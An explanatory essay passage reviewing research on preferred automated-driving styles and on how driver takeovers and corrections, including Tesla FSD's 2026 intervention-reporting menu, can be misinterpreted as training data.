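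The statistical test also seems to count each person's choice on each task separately, which overstates the evidence because only 15 people made the 60 choices. The simulator was a projection screen without motion, which may have made speed harder to judge. Participants could only pick the best of four styles, so the experiment doesn't show which style they would have wanted most.

### Later studies

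Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, ran a close follow-up in a motion simulator. Thirty-two people in Germany steered along a winding rural road while the car controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their steering. The car then drove them in four styles, in clear weather and in rain. In the passive style, it cut corners less and reacted more strongly to oncoming lorries.

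| Steering style | Comfort (out of 10) | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.92 | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 7.06 | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 5.73 | 3.04 |

The passive style scored significantly better than the replay on all three measures. At the end, only 18% of participants said they had clearly recognised their own driving. However, half the participants had never used a driving simulator before, and a replay repeats any clumsy steering, so some of them may have disliked the wobbles more than the style. The experiment also used the same kind of speed control throughout, so it provides little evidence about preferred speeds or gaps.

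*From Manual to Automated Driving* (Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study, found that 28 participants generally wanted adaptive cruise control to keep a larger gap to the car ahead than they kept themselves, although this depended on their driving style. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove on a simulated motorway and then adjusted an automated car through an on-screen menu. With their final settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, followed at a larger distance and kept closer to the centre of the lane.

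The changes in speed and gap are better evidence of a preference than the changes in steering and lane position. Software can steer more steadily than a person whatever the settings, and lane position isn't among the settings the paper lists. Shah and colleagues also describe many participants' preferences as inversely related to their manual driving, which may reflect the same shift towards caution. If the researchers standardised both sets of drives together, a uniform shift would put manual drives on one side of the average and automated drives on the other.

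Other studies contradict or limit this finding. Haselberger and colleagues list four earlier studies in which people preferred their own driving style and two, including Basu's, in which they didn't. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (2023), Vasile, Seitz and colleagues took 42 Mercedes-Benz employees along a real German motorway in an automated car that drove defensively. Aggressive drivers found it as safe as defensive drivers did, but significantly less comfortable. So people who want a car to drive more calmly than they do don't necessarily want it to drive as calmly as possible.

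People may not want a self-driving car to drive the way they believe they do. For *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed 352 people and scored aggressiveness from 0 to 1. Respondents' descriptions of their own driving averaged 0.48, while the style they wanted from a self-driving car averaged 0.38. Among those who trusted the technology, the two scores didn't differ significantly. The researchers conclude that trusting people want a car that drives like them, but a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

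Copying a person's manual driving looks like a poor default, because studies that used replays, settings and questionnaires all found that people prefer automation to drive more cautiously than they drive themselves. But most of these studies were small simulator experiments, and the difference varies too much between people and situations for a manufacturer to make every driver's style less aggressive by the same amount. Most also put people in the role of passengers, whereas *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2022) deals with partial automation, where the driver still has to supervise, and notes that the preferred style depends on trust and the scenario.

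### Why driving and being driven can call for different styles

A driver who brakes late knows the braking is coming, but a passenger finds out only when the car slows down. Terken and Pfleging quote a participant in an earlier study who "would not like to be driven by someone who drives the way I drive". In that study, both assertive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive automated car.

Basu and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. Vasile and colleagues suggest two reasons for caution: passengers can't easily predict the car's path, and they may be slow to intervene if they are doing something else. A driver who feels too close to an oncoming lorry on a rural road can move over at once, but a passenger has to rely on the car to do it.

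A longer gap in a partially automated car can also serve the same purpose as a shorter one in manual driving. Suppose a driver takes one second to react when the car ahead brakes. When supervising cruise control, the same driver first waits another second to see whether their own car will brake by itself. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap in seconds has to cover the whole delay, so two seconds with cruise control on leaves the same margin as one second with it off. A driver can therefore consistently want both gaps, and the software should learn the margin rather than the gap.

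People's preferred style may also change as they get used to a car. Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people who come to trust the technology may accept a more aggressive style. A profile learned in the first month could then be too cautious by the sixth.

### Comparisons and corrections

A car can drive in two styles and ask which one the person preferred, instead of learning from the person's own driving. The mathematics stays the same, so preferring the longer gap in 80% of comparisons again implies a reward difference of 1.39/β. But this difference describes how the person wants the car to drive, as long as the comparisons take place in the conditions where the car will use the answer.

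Comparing every pair of ten styles takes 45 comparisons, and people may not notice small differences. In Haselberger's experiment, half the participants said they had only partly noticed differences between the four styles. Liu and colleagues reduce the work by using rules to compare pairs of recordings. Such rules can rank driving from calm to aggressive, but not by how much a particular person likes it. The user then enters a style value, so someone could still choose a calmer style than their own driving would suggest.

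Another option is to ask people to drive the way they would want an automated car to drive, as Vasile and colleagues did for the second half of a route. The instruction at least tells people what the recording is for. But Basu and colleagues warn that people may be unable to demonstrate the style they want.

Corrections come from someone who is already using the automation. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, most of them at Porsche, tested a cruise control that slows for bends and speed limits and learns when a driver presses a pedal or changes the set speed. It treats a pedal correction as a late and exaggerated version of what the driver wanted:

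1. The software moves the start of the correction back along the road, because people react late. If the driver pressed the pedal from 100 to 200 metres, the correction now starts at 50 metres. The software limits this shift to three seconds of driving and reduces it near sharp bends.
2. It averages the driver's speed with its own plan, because people overreact. If the plan was 70 km/h and the driver went at 80, the new plan is 75.
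3. It smooths the result and uses it on the next drive. If the driver goes at 80 again, the plan rises to 77.5.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance drove the same 4.5-kilometre rural road several times in a simulator. Corrections were active for 55% of the driving time with the ordinary cruise control and 23% with the learning version. Satisfaction with the car's speeds rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5, and general satisfaction from 3.69 to 4.27. This test is more useful than checking how well software imitates someone, because participants rated the car after it had learned.

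The order was always the same, though, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants also knew that the car would adapt to them in some way. Six of them liked the learning version less overall. Several complained that it drove faster or slower than the displayed speed with no explanation. It also learned accidental inputs, which the affected drivers found irritating to undo.

The ordinary version never exceeded the speed limit, but the learning version could if the driver had done so. Corrections show how a driver wants the car to behave differently, but not whether it should comply. The software must also infer why the driver stepped in, a problem with using any takeover as training data.

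### When assistance changes the driver

All these methods assume that the driver's preference exists before the software tries to infer it. The feedback loop in the touchscreen example undermines that assumption, because the car learns from behaviour it has helped to shape. Melman and colleagues also point out that a reward function for driver and car together doesn't necessarily separate their contributions.

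The researchers use theories of homeostasis to explain why steering guidance led drivers to go faster in their speeding experiment. In these theories, drivers adjust their behaviour to keep something roughly constant, such as the difficulty or risk they feel. The extra speed cancelled the safety and comfort benefits that the guidance had provided at a fixed speed. Weaker guidance above the speed limit countered the speeding, and according to the researchers, drivers slowed down subconsciously.

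An invented example shows how a learning car could interpret such a driver's behaviour. Without help, the driver likes to travel at 80 km/h. Steering support leads the driver to go faster, and the software sets the level of support from the last speed it recorded, on the reasonable assumption that faster driving needs more help. In this example, the support adds half the amount by which the last recorded speed exceeded 70 km/h.

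| Drive | Speed added by the support | Recorded speed |
|---|---|---|
| Without support | 0 km/h | 80 km/h |
| 1 | 5 km/h | 85 km/h |
| 2 | 7.5 km/h | 87.5 km/h |
| 3 | 8.75 km/h | 88.75 km/h |

The driver's speed approaches 90 km/h. Every recording is accurate, and the driver's underlying preferences never change. Software that ignored the effect of its own assistance would infer that the driver prefers 90 km/h and might then set the cruise control to that speed.

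A driver who feels as comfortable at 90 with support as at 80 without it may sincerely prefer 90 while the support lasts, so 80 isn't obviously the true preference. The danger is that the car will apply the preference for 90 when the support is missing, for example where it can't detect the lane markings. The software should therefore store the level of support with each speed, and the designer should vary the support enough to see its effect. Occasional drives without support would also provide a baseline.

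Drivers' attention can change too. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial with a Volvo. Later in the trial, drivers were more likely to take their eyes off the road and their hands off the wheel with lane centring and cruise control on than when driving manually. A car that learned from those later weeks would learn from drivers whose habits had changed since they got it.

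Melman and colleagues also question whether drivers maximise a reward at all. Their laboratory believes that drivers keep their performance acceptable rather than optimal. A driver may be content with any gap between one second and two and a half, and drift within that range. Software that fits a precise weight to the drifting would learn a preference that the driver doesn't have. A more suitable model would leave the gap alone inside the range and react only when the driver would object.

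### Learned, fixed and chosen styles

Given these problems, a manufacturer could offer one cautious style to everyone. Regulators could test it thoroughly, and it would behave the same way in every car of that model. Haselberger's participants would mostly have been happy with the passive style.

But one style would not suit everyone. In Vasile's study, the more aggressive drivers were less comfortable in the defensive car. Saljoqi and colleagues found that people felt less safe when the available gaps didn't match their preference, which could discourage them from using the automation. A driver who switches off cruise control because it follows too closely loses any safety benefit it offered.

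Settings solve much of this without inference. A driver who presses the button for a longer gap has told the car what they want, at least for now. Shah and colleagues recommend combining presets with personal adjustments. In an earlier experiment by their group, most people settled on a stable set of values and often used the presets. Settings also keep the decision with the driver, which people seem to like. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people about in-car assistants and found that they wanted the assistants to have fairly little autonomy for most functions. On a scale where higher numbers mean more autonomy, the average preference was 1.73 for changing the driving mode and 2.77 for providing a weather update.

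Learning is most useful for details that no menu could reasonably cover. Schwager and colleagues cite their earlier finding that drivers consistently corrected the car's speed in a few particular bends on their commute, but not in similar bends elsewhere. Changing a general setting for cornering speed would correct the speed in those bends but make it wrong in the others. Few people would enter a speed for each bend, but software can learn one from the corrections a driver makes every morning.

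A better design might therefore start with a cautious preset, let the driver change it, and learn only from corrections that recur at the same place. The car could wait until the driver has parked before asking, for example, whether to take the bend by the school more slowly from now on. The driver could then refuse, or explain that they had slowed down because of roadworks that week. A driver who keeps a foot over the brake would still be better off with a button for setting the general following gap.

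## What a takeover says about the driver's wishes

When a Tesla owner wanted to charge his car at home in spring 2026, he would take over from Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, at his parking space and reverse in. The touchscreen then showed a menu of reasons for intervening, and he usually chose "Preference". In *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving*, an article for the Tesla news site Teslarati, he calls this answer a false positive. It suggests that he was unhappy with the car, when he was only doing a manoeuvre that FSD didn't yet offer.

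The car detected the takeover correctly, and the owner picked the closest answer on the menu. The misreading would come afterwards, if a developer or software treated the takeover as a complaint about the car's driving.

### Why developers collect takeovers

Takeovers help developers find mistakes. A fleet of cars records more driving than anyone can watch, but a team can review the half-minute around each takeover, when something is more likely to have gone wrong.

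Counting takeovers is also a way to measure progress. According to Fortune (2025), Elon Musk praised crowd-sourced data in January 2025 in which FSD's highway miles per critical intervention rose from 85 to 724 in about half a year. That July, Fortune (2025) called one crowd-sourced tracker the most reliable public data on Tesla's self-driving technology.

Takeovers can also help to train software that learns to drive by imitating people. People rarely let a car drift to the edge of its lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back. Once the software drifts there, it may keep making mistakes because it has never learned how to recover. If it has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each of 100 steps and never recovers, it spends about five steps off course on average. If it recovered after one step, the average would be 0.1. Takeovers supply the missing examples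 because they start from situations that the software's own driving led to.

A designer could have the software copy what the driver did after taking over, or discourage what the car did just before. The software could also estimate what the driver values, as in inverse reinforcement learning. It might assume that a driver takes over when

V(driving myself) − V(what I expect the car to do) > c

where V is how much the driver values each outcome and c is the effort and risk of taking over. The second term is the driver's expectation, which may be wrong. The car might have been about to do exactly what the driver wanted.

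Tesla hasn't said which of these methods it uses, if any. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD v14.3.2 is now rolling out* reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla invites drivers to "help Tesla improve Self-Driving" by selecting a reason. The notes also mention training on hard examples from the fleet but don't connect those examples to the menu. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'* describes the labels as a cleaner training signal, but that is Electrek's own interpretation.

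The evidence that the answers affect Tesla's priorities is slightly better. Infobae's *Tesla te obliga a hablar* (2026) cites the site Not a Tesla App as saying that the answers directly influence which features Tesla develops first. Musk has said that parking problems are the main reason drivers take over, and that FSD will be able to copy owners' parking habits at places they often visit.

### Reasons for taking over

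The interviews in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* show how varied the reasons are. The researchers recruited 103 users of Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier version of FSD, through online communities and interviewed them over Zoom. They categorized the answers about whether and why drivers disengage the system and when it disengages itself. Each reported category came up at least five times. The table gives examples, with a suggestion of what a developer could reasonably learn from each.

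| Reason | Example from the interviews | Possible lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The car changed lane as a motorcycle approached quickly from behind | The manoeuvre was wrong, whoever was driving |
| Discomfort | The car would probably get through the corners safely, but not in the way the driver would | This driver wants another style |
| Route | The map was wrong at one corner of a freeway | Correct the map |
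| Courtesy | The car crept forward, and other drivers might think it was about to dart out | Make the car's movements easier to predict |
| Haste | The driver was late and the car was too cautious | Perhaps none, if the driver wanted to speed |
| Enjoyment | The driver wanted to accelerate hard from the lights | None |
| Curiosity | The driver tried each update on the same stretches of road | Little about the driver's everyday wishes |
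| Missing manoeuvre | The car couldn't reverse into the driveway | Add the manoeuvre |

The last driver wanted to teach the car by showing it once how to back in, much as Musk proposed years later.

Some takeovers reflect a passenger's wishes rather than the driver's. Several men said their wives refused to ride with FSD Beta on. Other takeovers reflect a wish the car shouldn't satisfy. After the US regulator stopped FSD Beta from rolling slowly through stop signs, some drivers complained about the full stops, and one used the system less. Software that copied how these drivers treat stop signs could learn to break the law.

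Drivers also take over because they fear what the car will do. One described turning left through a gap in oncoming traffic and wondering whether the car would accelerate hard enough: "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out". The researchers point out that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, since it isn't clear that the car would have crashed. The record doesn't show what the car would have done, because the driver took over first.

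The automation can also switch itself off, sometimes because it misreads the driver. One person said Autopilot switched off although their hand was resting on the wheel. Another was warned to take over and blamed their sunglasses, which seemed to stop the car from telling whether they were paying attention. Someone reading a log that recorded only when the automation stopped could attribute these events to the driver's wishes.

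The interviews are better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common they are. Respondents described their own behaviour from memory, and the sample was 91% men and 30% engineers. Most had chosen to test unfinished software, so curiosity is probably more common among them than among ordinary drivers.

### Tesla's reporting menu

Before April 2026, drivers could ignore FSD's request for feedback and it would disappear after a few seconds. Version 14.3.2 introduced a menu that stayed on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice note. Tesla changed it several times:

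| 2026 | Options |
|---|---|
| Late April | Preference, Comfort, Critical, Other |
| A few days later | Navigation replaces Other |
| By 1 May | Preference, Discomfort, Navigation, Critical, in a smaller menu |
| By June | Navigation, Parking, Critical, Other |
| November | FSD v15 has no menu |

The change to "Navigation" followed complaints from owners. Teslarati's *Tesla begins probing owners on FSD's navigation errors* mentions wrong speed limits, poor routes and cars that drove to the back of a building instead of the main entrance. In the first menu, a driver with any of these problems might have chosen "Other", along with everyone else whose reason wasn't listed.

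"Navigation" makes an answer more specific, but the options still overlap. "Navigation" and "Parking" describe a part of the driving task, "Critical" describes how serious the problem was, and "Preference" and "Discomfort" describe the driver. A driver who stops the car from turning into a one-way street could correctly choose either "Navigation" or "Critical". Two short questions, about what happened and how serious it was, would avoid this overlap, but the driver would have to tap the screen twice.

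None of the menus had an option for "nothing was wrong". From June, the owner who reverses into his space could choose "Parking", but so could a driver who took over because the car was about to scrape a pillar.

### What a learner would conclude from "Preference"

Software that copied the owner's actions would learn to reverse into his space, which is useful on evenings when he wants to charge the car. If the software instead discouraged whatever the car did before the takeover, it would learn to avoid a good approach to the space, and might stop too early next time or look for another space.

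Software that estimated his values would correctly infer that he preferred his own parking to what he expected from the car, but it would still have to guess why. His manoeuvre left the car facing the other way, and it probably also differed in speed, timing and steering. If the software attributed his preference to speed, it might start to park more slowly, although he had no complaint about the speed.

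The driver's next action would help to show why they took over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 drivers take over within 50 metres of their destination and choose "Preference". Of these, 600 want a manoeuvre that the car doesn't offer and 400 dislike how it is approaching. Software that treats every such label as a complaint would be wrong about 600 drivers. Suppose also that 90% of the first group select reverse gear within ten seconds, but only 10% of the second do.

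| | Wanted a missing manoeuvre | Disliked the approach |
|---|---|---|
| Selected reverse | 540 | 40 |
| Didn't select reverse | 60 | 360 |

Of the drivers who selected reverse, 93% wanted the missing manoeuvre, while 86% of the others disliked the approach. A car records which gear it is in, so software could distinguish the two groups without asking the driver another question.

Other records would help explain why this owner takes over. If he plugs the car in afterwards, and lets FSD park on evenings when he doesn't plug it in, charging is a likely explanation. If he parks in the space the car was heading for, he probably didn't object to its choice.

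The developer also needs to keep track of what FSD could do at the time of each takeover. Once the car can reverse in on request, the same takeover would suggest that it reversed badly, or that the owner hadn't found the setting. The label "Preference" would then mean something different on old recordings than on new ones.

### Feeling safe when the car does something else

Suryana and colleagues analysed the same interviews to compare how the car drove with how people felt about it. They used only the answers to open-ended questions, from 99 of the 103 interviews. A program searched for words about a driving task, such as "brake", and checked the next 20 words for terms about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely". The researchers then read each passage and judged whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, meaning that it had done what the driver wanted.

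Each cell below gives the number of passages in which the car tracked the driver's reasons, then the number in which it didn't.

| Task | Felt safe | Felt unsafe | Trusted the car | Lacked trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Braking | 19 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Changing lane | 9 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Keeping in lane | 11 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

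In all 37 passages about feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what the driver wanted. The same was true of 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe. One driver braked manually whenever the car slowed too late for a stop sign, yet had never felt unsafe. Another tapped the brake at any moment of uncertainty, went "in and out of FSD all the time" and grew more comfortable with practice. Software that treated these takeovers as a loss of trust would be wrong about both drivers.

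Suryana and colleagues suggest that people stay comfortable because taking over is easy and the car has usually driven well before. They also cite a study by Ma and Zhang in which aggressive drivers were more likely to take over from a car that drove defensively. The number of takeovers therefore depends on how well the car's driving style matches the driver's, as well as on the car's mistakes.

The 13 passages include some doubtful cases. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that looked no faster but was faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, presumably because the driver hadn't expected the move. But if the driver wanted to get ahead, the car arguably did what they wanted.

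The numbers are counts of passages, not people, so a talkative driver could contribute several. The word "comfort" was on the lists for both safety and trust, so the two columns don't measure entirely separate feelings. The researchers recommend checking such reports against data from the cars.

### Takeovers that don't happen

One of the drivers who felt safe even though the car didn't brake as they wanted kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. As at Key Largo, pressing the accelerator can override the car's speed control without switching off its steering. If this driver presses the pedal whenever the car starts to brake, a log that counts only full takeovers won't record these overrides. A developer might then conclude that the driver was content with the braking, when the driver was guarding against it for the whole trip.

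The same driver said the car stopped well and comfortably at traffic lights. A single braking score would therefore be misleading, whether high or low. A log of each pedal press and what the car was reacting to at the time would be more useful.

When a driver doesn't take over, the inequality above implies at most that the car's expected driving was no more than c worse than the driver's own. Drivers therefore put up with many small faults. Tesla may also have raised c unintentionally, because a takeover brought up a menu that the driver couldn't dismiss. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10* (2026), the car also displays the distance driven without an intervention and the owner's longest streak, which gives an owner close to a record a small reason to let the car continue. There are no data on how often either feature discourages takeovers, and most drivers would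 presumably ignore both in an emergency.

Drivers also can't correct a fault they don't notice. Suppose FSD makes 1,000 jerky stops and passes 1,000 parked cars too closely. Every driver notices a jerky stop, and 60% take over. Only 20% notice how close the parked cars are, and all of them take over. The log contains 600 takeovers for jerky stops and 200 for parked cars. A developer who judged how common faults were by counting takeovers would think jerky stops were three times as common, although the two faults are equally common and passing too closely could be more dangerous.

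Parking could be the main cause of takeovers even if FSD's most dangerous faults were elsewhere, because almost every trip ends with parking, the driver is usually watching, and taking over at walking pace is easy. In an extreme example, the Mountain View log contains the driver's steering corrections from two mornings when he noticed the error, but none from the morning he died.

Other drivers don't use the system where they expect to have to take over. One person in the disengagement study switched Autopilot off before the freeway corner where the map was wrong and on again afterwards. Another stopped using FSD Beta on any stretch of road where it had behaved very badly a few times after an update. After a car braked hard for no reason on an interstate, its owner didn't use the system for about a month.

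When drivers learn where to switch FSD off, the software can look better than it is. Suppose a driver makes ten trips of 10 miles, with a critical intervention at the same bad junction on every trip and one more elsewhere on a single trip. That is 11 critical interventions in 100 miles, or about one every 9 miles. The driver then learns to switch FSD off for half a mile around the junction, which counts as a planned change, not a critical intervention. Over the next ten trips, the driver uses FSD for 95 miles and makes one critical intervention. The distance per critical intervention has increased about tenfold, although the software is the same.

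The rise from 85 to 724 miles may still reflect much better software. Measuring the improvement would require comparing the versions on the same roads with similar drivers. Developers could also review random stretches of driving without a takeover, and record where drivers switch the system off and how long they leave it off.

### Whether asking the driver helps

Requiring an answer produces more labels, but not necessarily better ones. Electrek reports that some drivers tapped a random option to clear the screen. Others pressed the microphone button twice, which sent an empty voice note. Infobae reports that by June Tesla had blocked this shortcut by requiring recordings to last at least three seconds. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* says many annoyed owners chose "Critical" every time.

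A few drivers who answer carelessly can make a rare label unreliable. Suppose that five takeovers in 100 are truly critical and drivers label all five correctly. If drivers also carelessly choose "Critical" for a fifth of the other 95, the label appears 24 times and is correct only five times. If the menu were optional and drivers answered it honestly after 30% of takeovers, it would produce an average of 1.5 critical labels per 100 takeovers, all correct, which is still 15,000 per million. But drivers who answer may differ from those who don't, so an optional menu would be a poorer guide to how common each reason is.

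The menu appeared just after the takeover, when the driver might be dealing with whatever had gone wrong, and answering it meant looking at the touchscreen. The smaller version left other controls usable, and Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) quotes a tester who liked being able to answer it later. A developer could delay the menu until the car is parked, but by then a driver may not remember the third of five takeovers.

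A voice note can hold far more information than a label. "I'm backing in because I need to charge" would explain the owner's case, and he could say it without looking at the screen. Electrek's editor says some of the junctions and other problems he reported through FSD's feedback system improved in later updates, though Tesla might have fixed them anyway. According to Tesla North, the notes are anonymous. If Tesla can't link a note to a driver, it could use the note to correct a map or add a manoeuvre, but not to learn how one owner likes to park.

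A driver can explain honestly and in detail why they took over, but can't report what the car would have done next. A developer could find that out by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator and letting the software continue, provided that the simulated road users react realistically.

Some corrections may need no explanation. The cruise control that Schwager and colleagues tested learned from drivers' corrections without asking the drivers to explain them. But its task was easier than FSD's, because a correction could only mean that the driver wanted a different speed at that place. When a driver takes over from FSD, the speed, steering and route can all change at once.

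It is unclear whether Tesla removed the menu in November because of the complaints or because it no longer needed the answers. Teslarati expects Tesla's software to work out for itself why drivers take over. That seems plausible when a driver selects reverse at a parking space, but less so when a driver takes over out of courtesy, since the car may record nothing that distinguishes courtesy from impatience.

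One question about a repeated pattern, like the one about the bend by the school, would burden drivers less than a menu after every takeover. For the owner who reverses into his space, a setting would be simpler still. According to Tesla's July release notes, drivers can choose an arrival option, such as a driveway or a car park, and the car saves preferred parking positions for each destination. The notes don't specify whether a driver can choose which way the car faces. If the owner could set the direction once, a later takeover at his space would be much better evidence that the car had done something wrong.
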